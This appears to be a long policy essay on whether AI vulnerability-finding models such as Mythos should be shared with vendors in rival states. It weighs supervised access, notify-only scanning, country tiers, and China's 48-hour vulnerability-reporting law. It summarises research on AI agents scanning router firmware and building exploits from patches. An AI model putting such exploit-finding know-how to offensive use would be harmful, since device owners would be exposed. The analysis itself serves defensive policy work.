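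Router security fits this shared interest only partly. Fixing every flaw would keep out criminals, but it would also keep out American and Chinese spies, so both governments would lose a way to spy. They might find it easier to begin with flaws that criminals are already exploiting, because spies can't expect to keep those to themselves for long. Starting with those flaws would require no access to Mythos, but it would show whether vendors and governments act on a warning from the other side.

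### A supervised session

A vendor could also use the model without getting an ordinary account. Anthropic, or a laboratory that both governments trusted, could host the model on computers cut off from the internet. The vendor would upload the source code for one product, and the host would build it and compare the result with the firmware on sale, to confirm that the vendor had submitted its own code. The host's staff would then run a fixed set of tasks, such as searching for flaws, drafting repairs and testing them. The vendor's engineers could see the results but not type their own requests.

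| Safeguard | What it stops | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| The session accepts only the vendor's own product | Searches of competitors' private code or live systems | Discovery of flaws in free components that other products share |
| The host chooses the tasks | Requests for attack tools, and most copying of the model through its answers | Misuse of legitimate findings |
| The host logs and reviews the session | Bulk downloads and unusual activity | An engineer remembering a flaw and describing it to an official |
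| The host keeps the exploit code | Handing over a ready-made attack | Someone rebuilding the attack from the repair |
| The host releases findings in small batches | A large stock of known, unpatched flaws at the vendor | A leak of the current batch |

The host could reduce the problem with shared components by reporting flaws in them to the open-source maintainers first and telling the vendor only when a public fix was ready.

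Withholding every finding until a patch ships is the hardest safeguard to design, though it sounds the most reassuring. Somebody at the vendor has to read a patch before signing it, and the patch shows roughly where the flaw is. The vendor could sign the file without reading it, but then an American company would be putting code that nobody at the manufacturer had checked into millions of Chinese cameras. No sensible vendor would agree to that, and camera owners shouldn't want it either. China's 48-hour rule may also require the vendor to report a flaw long before it finishes the repair.

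Releasing findings in batches is more realistic. Suppose the model finds 200 flaws and the vendor can fix ten a month. If the vendor gets the whole list at once, an intelligence service that obtains it has 200 flaws to choose from, and the last of them stays open for 20 months. Together, the flaws spend 2,100 months known to the vendor but unpatched. If the host instead sends ten flaws at a time, starting with the worst, and waits for an update to ship before sending more, the total falls to 200. Flaws not yet sent would still be in the cameras, but the vendor couldn't have fixed them any sooner.

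The vendor might still refuse, because the host would at first hold a list of 190 unpatched flaws in Chinese cameras that the vendor didn't know about. If the host were American, Beijing would worry that US intelligence officers might ask for the list, as Washington worries that Chinese officers might. A host in a neutral country would ease this worry, but Anthropic would then have to either put its most closely guarded model on someone else's computers or have the vendor's source code sent to its own.

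### A vendor that can patch can also leak

No design removes the central objection that an engineer who understands a flaw well enough to repair it also understands it well enough to tell the Ministry of State Security. Some supporters might reply that the ministry gains little, because a government that can give orders to a camera maker can already demand the source code and search it, or have the company send out a malicious update with a valid signature. In a comment on Eoyang's article, Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, raises the related possibility that the risk is different for anyone who still regularly installs software patches from China.

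This reply is fair but incomplete. A signed malicious update implicates the company and could ruin its exports, while an attacker who uses an ordinary flaw can blame criminals. Intelligence services therefore have a reason to want flaws even in the software of companies they control. A search with a Mythos-class model would give them more flaws than their own staff could find, unless they already have a comparable model.

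Who owns the device matters as well. The shopkeeper in Brazil probably has more to fear from thieves and botnets than from Chinese intelligence, so a repair is worth having even if the Chinese government learns of the flaw two months early. A foreign ministry with the same camera in its lobby may reasonably prefer that nobody in China look for the flaw.

The strength of the objection therefore depends on how often flaws that Chinese companies report to their government are used in attacks before a patch is available, and on how soon someone else, including a Chinese lab or a criminal group, would have found the same flaws. A vendor's nationality doesn't settle either question. If others would have found most of the flaws within a few months, keeping the vendor out protects very little.

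The vendor's record of fixing flaws matters just as much. A camera maker that ships fixes within weeks and installs them automatically gives a spy little time to use a leaked flaw. A router maker that takes a year, and then posts the update on a website its customers never visit, would be a poor candidate for early access even if its government never asked it for anything.

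## Scanning foreign software and reporting the flaws instead of sharing the AI

Under the notify-only approach, a foreign vendor receives reports of flaws in its software but no access to the AI model that found them. Anthropic already reports flaws to open-source projects this way. Since August, it has also let companies scan their own code with Mythos 5 and see only the results, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). Scanning the software of a router maker in Shenzhen is harder because the source code is secret and the company may not have agreed to the scan.

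### From a firmware file to a published flaw

The scanning team first needs a copy of the software. Open-source code is free to download. For a router, the team can often download an update file from the vendor's website and unpack it to get the programs that run on the device. If the vendor encrypts its updates or doesn't post them, someone may have to buy a router and read the firmware off its memory chip.

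The AI then searches the software for flaws. *LLMs as Firmware Experts* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a search of the firmware for the Archer C2, a TP-Link home router. The model lists the folders, picks the one that holds the router's web pages, and opens a program there that handles requests from a browser. It looks for passwords that the developers left in the file. It also traces user input from where it enters the program to any place where the program passes it to the operating system as a command. If nothing filters that input along the way, an attacker may be able to take over the router through its settings page.

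To confirm a suspected flaw, someone has to run proof-of-concept code against a test router or software that imitates one. For its open-source work, Anthropic (2026) has engaged six outside security firms to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, and write the report to the maintainer.

Anthropic sends its report to the vendor's security contact, if it has one. It includes a draft patch only where it has the source code, so a router maker would normally get a description of the flaw and have to write the patch itself. The vendor's deadline is 90 days for anything Anthropic reports in 2026. From January 1, 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* cuts this to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, with 14 more days on request for a vendor that is making progress. Once a patch is out, Anthropic generally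 waits another 30 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install it.

### What the AI misses without source code

Recent studies only partly support the assumption, made by supporters of full access, that the model works much better with the vendor's source code. In *MobileCybench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had five AI agents attack 13 Android apps with and without the source code. Without it, the agents had only the scrambled app file that any user can download. They succeeded in 32.8 percent of the test setups with source code and 28.8 percent without it. The source code made more difference to the number of distinct flaws they found, which was 17 with it and 12 without.

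The gap is probably wider for routers, because Android apps keep more of their original structure than compiled router programs do. All 13 apps are also open source, so the models may have seen their code in training.

Microsoft Windows is a better test because its source code is secret. In *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries*, Lee, Kim and Zhang (2026) built SLYP, a system that gives a model tools to reconstruct a program's logic from its compiled file and to watch the program run. On a set of Windows components with 64 vulnerable functions, SLYP found all 64, while the standard coding agents Codex and Claude Code found 61 and 49. Proving the flaws by triggering a crash was much harder. SLYP did so in 67.5 percent of cases, and the standard agents never did until the researchers gave them the same tools. SLYP also found 39 zero-days, which the team reported to Microsoft for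 $203,000 in bounties.

Router firmware mixes programs, scripts and settings files, and a flaw may depend on several of them. The system that Zhang, Chen and colleagues built to scan this firmware found 1,802 flaws with 71 percent precision, so roughly three in ten alerts were false. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes similar trouble with small embedded devices. Agents told only to find flaws in the firmware often produced guesses that nobody could confirm. They did better when they had the source code of the firmware's open-source components, reverse-engineering tools, and a person who insisted on proof.

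This is a problem for notify-only because outsiders are least effective at scanning the vendor's private code, which only the vendor can repair. They scan a router's open-source parts most effectively, but they can send repairs for those to the maintainers without involving the vendor.

### Why few reports have led to patches so far

By November 2, 2026, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws, more than half of them without outside review, to 680 projects. It knew of patches for 629, or about 12 percent of those it had reported.

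The 14 percent patch rate that circulated in June comes from a different set of flaws. By May 22, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- and critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Mythos is too dangerous for the public* applied the percentage to more than 10,000 flaws that Glasswing partners had found in their own software, but outsiders can't count how many of those the partners have fixed.

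The 217 fixes that Patrick Garrity counted are also a narrower measure than Anthropic's 629. They are the findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, even if they never answered the report. Both numbers will probably rise. In September, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) found that about 10 percent of the 26,153 findings at the time had reached maintainers. Anthropic therefore seems to have sent roughly half of its reports since then, and many projects have had less than 90 days to respond.

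Still, AI now finds flaws much faster than people can deal with them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found under 20 percent of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026. The number of people who check reports and repair code has not grown nearly as much. Anthropic wrote in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

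Weak reports take up the same people's time. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool built into a huge number of devices, spent hours in May on five "confirmed" findings from Mythos and found one low-severity flaw. Of 34 later reports from Anthropic's scanning service, curl rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has an interest in the subject, but the complaint is credible. Claude also tends to overstate severity. Among flaws that both had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, compared with 51.3 percent for maintainers.

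Anthropic's own accuracy rate is much higher, at 94.2 percent, but it covers only the one-sixth of findings that outside firms reviewed. It also counts duplicates and real bugs that the maintainers don't plan to fix.

Filtering AI findings before reporting them helps. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot with six open-source projects in which GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 checked reports.

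Organizations that run the AI on their own code have moved faster. Companies used a weaker public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in about three weeks this spring. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported in June that many Glasswing partners also have the model write patches. It attributes the difference in speed largely to the fact that companies repair their own code, while open-source projects often depend on volunteers. A router maker has paid engineers, so it might do better than the open-source projects under notify-only. But the comparison still favors access, because the companies that fixed flaws quickly could use the AI themselves.

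None of this evidence comes from vendors in rival states. The CVE records that Anthropic had published by November 2 cover open-source projects, and none concerns a commercial product of a Chinese or Russian company. They include nginx, a web server created by a Russian programmer but now owned by the American company F5. This evidence therefore can't show how a Chinese router maker would react to 40 AI-written reports. The router maker's handling of ordinary flaw reports would be a better guide.

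### Who may scan somebody else's router?

OpenAI allows Daybreak users to test only systems that they own, operate or have explicit authorization to test. Anthropic's disclosure policy covers closed-source software only where the company has "appropriate authorization", and its commercial scanner is for "code you own", as SecurityWeek reports. Someone who buys a router owns the hardware but usually has only a license to use the firmware, and that license may forbid reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from the finished file). American copyright rules allow some good-faith security research on lawfully obtained devices, but they don't cancel the license or change an AI company's terms. A security firm that buys a Hikvision camera therefore can't assume that it may scan the firmware with Mythos or GPT-6 Cyber.

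The simplest solution is to ask the vendor for permission to scan its software. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) does this for open source projects, whose maintainers enroll for free scans and receive the reports without human review. A router maker could enroll a product on similar terms without handing over its source code, though it might still object to an American company holding a list of the product's flaws.

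A large customer could get around a refusal. A telecom company that supplies routers to half a million homes often owns them, and it could make the right to test the firmware a condition of its next order. The company would need its own Daybreak approval, because an approved security firm may not use its access on behalf of customers. OpenAI does have a separate partner program for outside work. This seems the most practical approach for routers, but it would help less with cheap cameras, which people buy one at a time.

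A government could also authorize a national laboratory to scan imported devices. And anyone may scan the open-source parts, whoever sells the router.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a Chinese company has one million home routers in use abroad, and a Mythos-class model with full access could find 100 serious flaws in them. These numbers are invented, and the example is meant to show how the answer depends on them.

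Without access to the AI, the vendor finds and fixes 10 of the flaws in a year on its own. Under notify-only, outsiders' reports bring the total to 40. With a supervised session on its own source code, the vendor fixes 70, and works faster because the model helps write and test the repairs. China's 48-hour rule gives the state the same high chance of learning about each flaw under all three policies.

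Criminals carry out 1,000 break-ins through each flaw that stays unfixed. The state carries out 10 break-ins a day through each flaw it knows about, until the owners have a patch. Supervised access also carries a 1 percent chance that somebody uses the model, or what it revealed, to attack other companies' software and causes a million break-ins there.

| | Exclusion | Notify-only | Supervised access |
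|---|---|---|---|
| Devices exposed | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flaws fixed, out of 100 | 10 | 40 | 70 |
| Days until owners have the patch | 90 | 90 | 30 |
| Chance the state learns of a flaw before the patch | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Break-ins through unfixed flaws | 90,000 | 60,000 | 30,000 |
| Break-ins by the state before patches | 8,100 | 32,400 | 18,900 |
| Expected break-ins on other software | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
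| Total | 98,100 | 92,400 | 58,900 |

Notify-only is only slightly better than exclusion here. Each extra report prevents 1,000 criminal break-ins, but it also gives the state a 90 percent chance of using the flaw for 90 days, which adds an expected 810 state break-ins. If patches took longer than about 111 days to reach owners, reporting would do more harm than good. If a state break-in is three times as harmful as a criminal one, as a foreign ministry might think, the limit falls to 37 days.

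Where vendors must report flaws to the state, withholding the model therefore doesn't keep the state from learning of them, because a notification passes a flaw on just as a scan by the vendor would. In the example, the state learns of 63 flaws under supervised access and 36 under notify-only, but supervised access leaves it a third of the time to use each one. Supervised access also leads to more and faster repairs, but it carries the risk that the model will be misused against other companies' software. Notify-only would be the better choice if the chance of that misuse were above roughly 4 percent, rather than the example's 1 percent. An ordinary account, without a supervisor choosing the tasks, could plausibly carry a risk that high.

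The reporting rule matters a great deal. If the state learned of only one flaw in ten, notify-only would bring the total down to 63,600, compared with 90,900 for exclusion, and sending reports would be an easy decision. The example also assumes that the state wouldn't have found the flaws on its own. If it would have, telling the vendor adds little risk.

The table counts days until owners have the patch, because releasing a patch also helps attackers. In *CyberBinGym*, Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the old and patched versions of 100 programs without source code. The best agent identified the repaired flaw in 88 cases and built a working exploit in 20. On a smaller set of 20 programs, seeing the patched version raised its success rate at building exploits from 10 to 25 percent. A router that doesn't update itself may therefore be less safe the week after a patch is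 released than the week before.

### Costs, silence and secrecy

Running the AI may cost less than paying people to check and fix what it finds. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in Claude credits for open-source security, but as The Next Web points out, credits don't supply maintainers. They don't supply people to test exploits on routers either. American companies and taxpayers could also fairly ask why they should pay for a Chinese firm's quality control. The best answer is that the router's users benefit, which suggests that telecom companies and importing governments should pay. They could recover the cost from the vendor as a condition of sale, since a vendor that never asked for a scan is unlikely to pay for one voluntarily.

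Some vendors will ignore the report. If Anthropic gets no reply within 15 days, it aims to bring in an outside coordinator, and it publishes at the deadline regardless. The threat of publication works on a company with a reputation to protect. When the vendor makes unbranded cameras, publication mostly hurts the owners, who can't repair the device and may never hear about the problem. The scanning team could publish only a warning and a workaround, but even this may reveal too much. The developer Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026). Telling telecom companies first, so that they can block the attack or replace the devices, would protect more people than a public notice alone.

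The hardest objection to answer is that the government behind the scan might keep the most useful flaws for its own spies. The United States has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. Anthropic is a private company, but that is unlikely to reassure the Chinese government.

Anthropic's ledger offers a partial check. It contains a dated hash of each finding the company has reported or plans to report, so a vendor can later verify how long Anthropic held the details. But the ledger can't reveal a finding that nobody entered, and in November it had 7,349 entries for 37,966 candidates. Most of the rest are probably waiting for review, though an outsider can't confirm this. Sending every result to the vendor as soon as the scan ends, as OSS Scanner does for open-source projects, would leave officials less time to hold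 anything back, but the vendor would have to sort out the false alarms itself.

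## Deciding access by country

A country rule would sort countries into tiers before any vendor applied for access. Vendors in closely allied countries would get broad access to the strongest security models, vendors in most other countries would get it with conditions, and vendors in rival states would get none. Supporters need to believe only that a government's laws and conduct are a good enough guide to what happens to an unpatched flaw in its territory, and that checking every company individually would take too long. They can still accept that there are exceptions, such as an unsafe Canadian vendor or a safe Chinese one.

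Washington has written a rule like this before, for AI chips, and never enforced it.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued what became known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Kharon, a company that tracks sanctions and trade risks, describes it as a worldwide, three-tier licensing framework for high-end chips and certain AI models.

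The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, whose companies could buy advanced chips with few limits. The bottom tier consisted of Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, which could expect to be refused. All other countries, including India, Brazil, Israel and Poland, were in the middle tier. Each could buy up to roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, and more if the buyer met strict security standards. A country's tier depended mainly on its security ties with Washington and on how well it kept sensitive technology from being resold.

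Access depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where its data center was located. An Indian bank's data center in London wasn't treated as British. A British cloud company could get a general authorization to build in middle-tier countries if it kept at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in the top tier and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that tier.

The rule also restricted exports of model weights, but only for the most powerful closed models, whose developers keep the weights secret. According to *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* (2026), a blog post, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and BIS estimated that fewer than five existed. Applications to send such weights to non-allied destinations faced a presumption of denial. A foreign customer who uses Mythos on Anthropic's servers never receives its weights,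 so even a fully enforced Diffusion Rule would not have controlled who could use Mythos. A country rule for cyber models would borrow the Diffusion Rule's ranking of countries but need another means of enforcement.

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, the law firm Akin reported in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). American allies and AI companies had objected that the rule would hurt competitiveness and innovation, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*. BIS stopped enforcing the rule immediately but didn't formally remove most of it, including the control on weights, until November 2026.

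### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

The regulation that removed it also closed a gap that had let Chinese companies rent time in, say, Malaysia on advanced chips they couldn't import. Since November 19, 2026, anyone exporting such chips has needed a license if they know the chips will go to a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold, which works out to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If data centers are networked to work as one, their computing power is added together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between them. Operators that already serve such customers above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a license.

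BIS wrote in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wanted to stop companies getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. The headquarters test has applied to chip exports since November 2023, wherever the buyer's office is, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

The new rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS thinks buyers there might pass them on. This in effect moves the five countries down a tier, though companies with American headquarters are mostly exempt. If a cyber rule used the same reasoning, a Brazilian software firm could lose access because of Brazil's reputation for reselling chips, even though that reputation is weak evidence of whether the firm would leak a flaw.

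The arms-embargo list is a poor fit for software flaws too. It includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but also Lebanon and the Democratic Republic of Congo, neither of which is known as a major hacking power. A cyber rule would need its own list, based on factors such as whether a state makes vendors report flaws to it and whether it attacks other countries' networks.

### The tiers that have emerged in practice

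Anthropic and OpenAI have both dealt with some governments earlier than others, though neither publishes a ranking of the countries it serves. Soon after Glasswing began, OpenAI started briefing the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, to get its members vetted for GPT-5.4-Cyber. American government applicants went through the same checks as companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*. Governments in an alliance could therefore be invited early but still have to pass an individual review.

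In May, OpenAI offered the European Union access through what it called an EU Cyber Action Plan. Quartz (2026) reported that the plan covered businesses, governments, cybersecurity authorities and bodies such as the EU's AI office, but that only vetted security teams could use GPT-5.5-Cyber. By late June, OpenAI said it had partnerships with EU institutions and with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). All of those countries were in the Diffusion Rule's top tier except Poland, which was in the middle tier.

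Reuters reported that South Korea joined Glasswing in June through the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), which handles cyber incidents. Samsung Electronics, SK hynix and SK Telecom were reportedly included too. All three had recently invested in Anthropic, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations including Korean firms and government*, so South Korea's treaty alliance with the United States may not be the only reason they were included. Despite that alliance, SK Telecom lost its place within days because American officials distrusted it.

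ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had the longest wait. Commission officials traveled to San Francisco in late May to negotiate, and on June 1 Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic would let ENISA into Glasswing. After the US ordered on June 12 that foreign nationals be denied access, ENISA learned that it could no longer join. Reports in early June that it already had access were premature. According to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*, some existing members, including the American industrial security firm Dragos, kept Mythos Preview, and outsiders did not know how Anthropic had chosen them.

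The restrictions ended on June 30, but at first only approved American organizations regained access to Mythos 5. ENISA received it in September, for defensive use only and without the newer version 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that had been among the first outside the United States to test the original Mythos, reportedly didn't get 5.1 either. When ENISA received Mythos 5, it already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, an EU spokesman told AFP, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

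The table gives the latest known position. Some entries date from June, and access may have changed since.

| Who | Anthropic's Mythos models | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| US organizations | First to regain Mythos 5; vetted ones can apply for Mythos 5.2 | Can apply to Daybreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tested the original Mythos; reportedly did not get 5.1 | Received GPT-5.4-Cyber for evaluation |
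| ENISA | Mythos 5 since September, for defensive use | Latest models, including GPT-6 Astra |
| South Korea | KISA, Samsung and SK hynix reportedly joined in June; SK Telecom removed | National partnership; some companies in Trusted Access |
| India | Reportedly part of the June expansion | Not on the June list of partner countries |
| China, Russia, Iran, North Korea | None | None |

For most of the summer, only the United States was in Anthropic's top tier, with even Britain and the EU in a lower tier. That may be changing, since *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the company's newest Mythos model as available to "vetted organizations" through its verification programs and doesn't limit access to American ones.

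### Three cases that a tier rule handles badly

Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI adopted a simple version in which a vendor's tier depended on where it was headquartered, as in the chip rules. Top-tier vendors could use the model after an identity check. Middle-tier vendors could use it in a supervised session or receive only its results. Bottom-tier vendors would get nothing.

Hikvision would be in the bottom tier, although many of its cameras are used in top-tier countries. A German hospital with Hikvision cameras would therefore have to wait for the company to find the flaws unaided. One remedy would be notify-only, with a top-tier government or a large customer requesting the scan and Hikvision receiving the findings. The EU will have some means of making the company act on them, because its Cyber Resilience Act, which applies fully from the end of 2027, requires vulnerability management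 for products sold in the EU, wherever they come from. But the findings would still reach a company subject to China's 48-hour rule, which the bottom tier was meant to prevent.

An allied vendor, such as a Swedish maker of industrial routers, might have its firmware team in Shenzhen. Judged by headquarters, it would go in the top tier, while KUKA would go in the bottom one because of its Chinese parent. Yet the Swedish company's findings would go to engineers whom Chinese officials could summon the same day. The company could promise to keep the findings from its Shenzhen office, but then someone in Sweden would have to learn the firmware well enough to repair it. Asking where each vendor's engineers work would catch this problem, but the tiers were supposed to avoid the need to examine individual companies.

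India is also a hard case, because early access could leave it dependent on the United States. Some Indian commentators urged the government to seek a place in Glasswing. Prakash (2026) replied in *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype*, an opinion article in the *Indian Express*, that India should stop asking. If India's power grids and banks came to depend on proprietary American models, the exact terms of a middle tier would matter little, since their protection could be "revoked by a whim of US foreign policy". Prakash would rather build on open models, which India can run on its own computers and nobody can switch off. These include Chinese models.

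The argument has two parts, and later events support the one about dependence. Less than two months after the article appeared, one American order led Anthropic to withdraw its newest models from everyone, and American organizations got Mythos 5 back more than two months before ENISA did. In July, the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) made much the same complaint, that "non-transparent, foreign-led processes" often determine who can use such models. India has good reason to worry if even the EU can lose access this way.

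Prakash's other claim, that open models can do the job, has weaker support. The article cites a strong result from a paper in which a group of AI agents running on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, found ten previously unknown flaws in Google Chrome. It also cites Aisle, a security company that reproduced many of Mythos's published findings with smaller open models, but flaws are much easier to find once their rough location is public. Neither result shows that open models would find most of what Mythos finds.

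India would also keep some of the benefit of early access if the United States withdrew it. If an Indian bank uses Mythos for three months and repairs 50 flaws, those flaws stay repaired after the bank loses access. Withdrawal would do much more harm if the bank relied on the model to monitor its network every day or had laid off its own security staff. A middle-tier country could sensibly accept early access for finding and fixing flaws while keeping an open model ready for daily work. Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India* (2026) reports that Indian organizations were among those offered access in June, subject to security checks, so some may already face this choice.

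### Tiers or individual vetting?

The alternative to a country rule is to judge each organization separately, as Anthropic does for its most permissive tier. The strongest argument for a country rule is that it reduces the work of reviewing applicants. Anthropic wrote in June that "hundreds of thousands" of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. If 200,000 applied and each careful review took ten hours, the reviews would take two million hours, or a year's work for about 1,100 people. If half the applicants came from top-tier countries and needed only an hour each, the work would take about 600 people. Anthropic already saves some of this effort another way, by reserving in-depth review for the riskiest kind of access.

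Predictability also seems to favor a published list. A vendor in Poland could look up its tier and plan around it, whereas SK Telecom had no published standard to consult. The European Commission complains that access programs often don't disclose their criteria or procedures. But a list can change quickly, as the chip rules show. The Diffusion Rule formally stayed on the books for about 18 months after its end was announced, and Morrison Foerster notes that this left companies unsure which parts still applied. Its replacement restricted five countries that many exporters hadn't expected it to cover.

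Politics also affects individual vetting. The White House resisted Glasswing's growth in April, reportedly because it was worried about misuse and about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve new members without slowing the government's own work. Both concerns had little to do with the applicant companies' qualifications. *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* calls the resulting limit informal pressure with no statute behind it. The post overlooks one advantage of informality. Officials can drop an objection as easily as they raise it, and by June they had let Glasswing grow.

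Country rules are weakest at preventing evasion. When the boundary is fixed, a dishonest applicant knows exactly what to fake, whether an address, a subsidiary or an owner. Companies kept finding ways around BIS's chip rules, so BIS extended them from the buyer's location to its headquarters, and then from who receives the chips to who uses them remotely. An AI company would probably have to keep tightening its rules too. A reviewer who examines an applicant closely can ask who will read the findings and where they work, and can notice that a new firm in Singapore has no customers. Reviewers also miss things, but their questions are harder to prepare for because the applicant hasn't seen them in advance.

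A public ranking offends more countries than it needs to. The Diffusion Rule put ten of the EU's 27 members in the top tier and the rest in the middle, although goods and people move freely among them. Greece, where ENISA has its headquarters, was in the middle tier. A strict copy of the rule would have given the EU's cybersecurity agency less access than the companies it advises in Germany. Refusing one organization can draw less attention, though ENISA's experience shows that a refusal becomes public when the applicant is a public body. A ranking does give governments something to work toward. If the published standard for the top tier were, for example, a law against forcing vendors to hand over unpatched flaws, a middle-tier country could pass such a law and move up.

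Anthropic's system already combines the two approaches, using a country list to exclude rival states and reviewing all other applicants individually. Adding a fast track for allies would save the most work, because most applicants probably come from allied countries. Wrongly admitting one of them is also least likely to help a hostile government. The fast track would still need an exception for vendors like the Swedish one whose developers are in Shenzhen.

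An access arrangement would do little for India or the EU if Washington could still end it overnight. The European Commission is preparing for that possibility with guidance on access to cyber models, due by the end of 2026, which should cover what European bodies do if a company or a foreign government withdraws a model. A better arrangement would also include a promise of notice, such as 60 days, before an organization loses access, unless there is evidence of misuse. The organization could then finish repairing the flaws it had already found. Anthropic can't make that promise alone, because a US order would override it. The US government could, and it would give up very little by offering it to countries it already trusts with the model.

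## Does the Chinese state see the flaws that vendors find?

The arguments about early access so far assume that once a vendor in China knows of a flaw, the Chinese government soon knows too, and that government hackers may use the flaw before a patch is out. Chinese law largely establishes the first point. The second is an inference, drawn mostly from cases that don't involve a vendor reporting a flaw in its own product.

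### What the 2021 regulations require

China's industry ministry, its internet regulator and its police ministry issued the Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities in July 2021, and they took effect that September. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, a law firm's commentary by Duan and Xie, lists three groups that must obey them: companies that provide hardware or software, network operators, and people or organizations that look for, collect or publish flaws. According to Garrigues' *China sets new rules on security vulnerability of network products*, a network operator is anyone who owns or manages a network, so the term probably covers most companies.

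The 48-hour rule in Article 7 applies to providers, such as camera makers. A provider must check a suspected flaw immediately, assess how far the damage could spread, arrange a repair, and report the flaw to the industry ministry's platform within two days. It must also tell customers how to protect themselves and, if the flaw is in another company's component, warn the supplier. According to Mok's (2021) English summary of the *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, the duty begins "upon discovering or being informed" of a flaw, so notify-only reports trigger it too.

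Dakota Cary, a researcher who obtained a copy of the ministry's submission form, described it in an interview with The Record, *Vulnerability laws create ‘bug bounties with Chinese characteristics’*. The form has fields for the product, its manufacturer, whether anyone else knows about the flaw, and exactly how to trigger it. Uploading proof-of-concept code is optional. The host of a supervised session could therefore keep the exploit code from the vendor, but the vendor would still have to give the ministry much of what it needs to write its own exploit.

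A vendor that refuses to correct a violation, or causes serious harm, faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (up to about $70,000), and the manager responsible faces a fine of up to 100,000 yuan. Those sums are trivial for Hikvision, but a Chinese company has many other reasons to stay on good terms with its regulators.

The regulations encourage independent researchers to report flaws to the ministry but don't explicitly require it. Researchers may not publish a flaw before the vendor has dealt with it unless they first assess the risk with the vendor and report to the industry and police ministries. They may not release attack tools or exaggerate a flaw's severity, and during major national events they need police approval to publish anything about flaws. They may not give unpublished details to anyone overseas except the product's maker, so a researcher in Shenzhen can report an unpublished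 Windows flaw to Microsoft but not to Anthropic or a foreign CERT.

Lawyers disagree about whether the two-day duty to report flaws covers network operators. Duan and Xie list no such duty for operators, only a duty to verify and repair flaws in their own systems. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, applies the deadline to operators as well. On that reading, a Chinese bank that finds a flaw in a Cisco router has to tell the ministry within two days.

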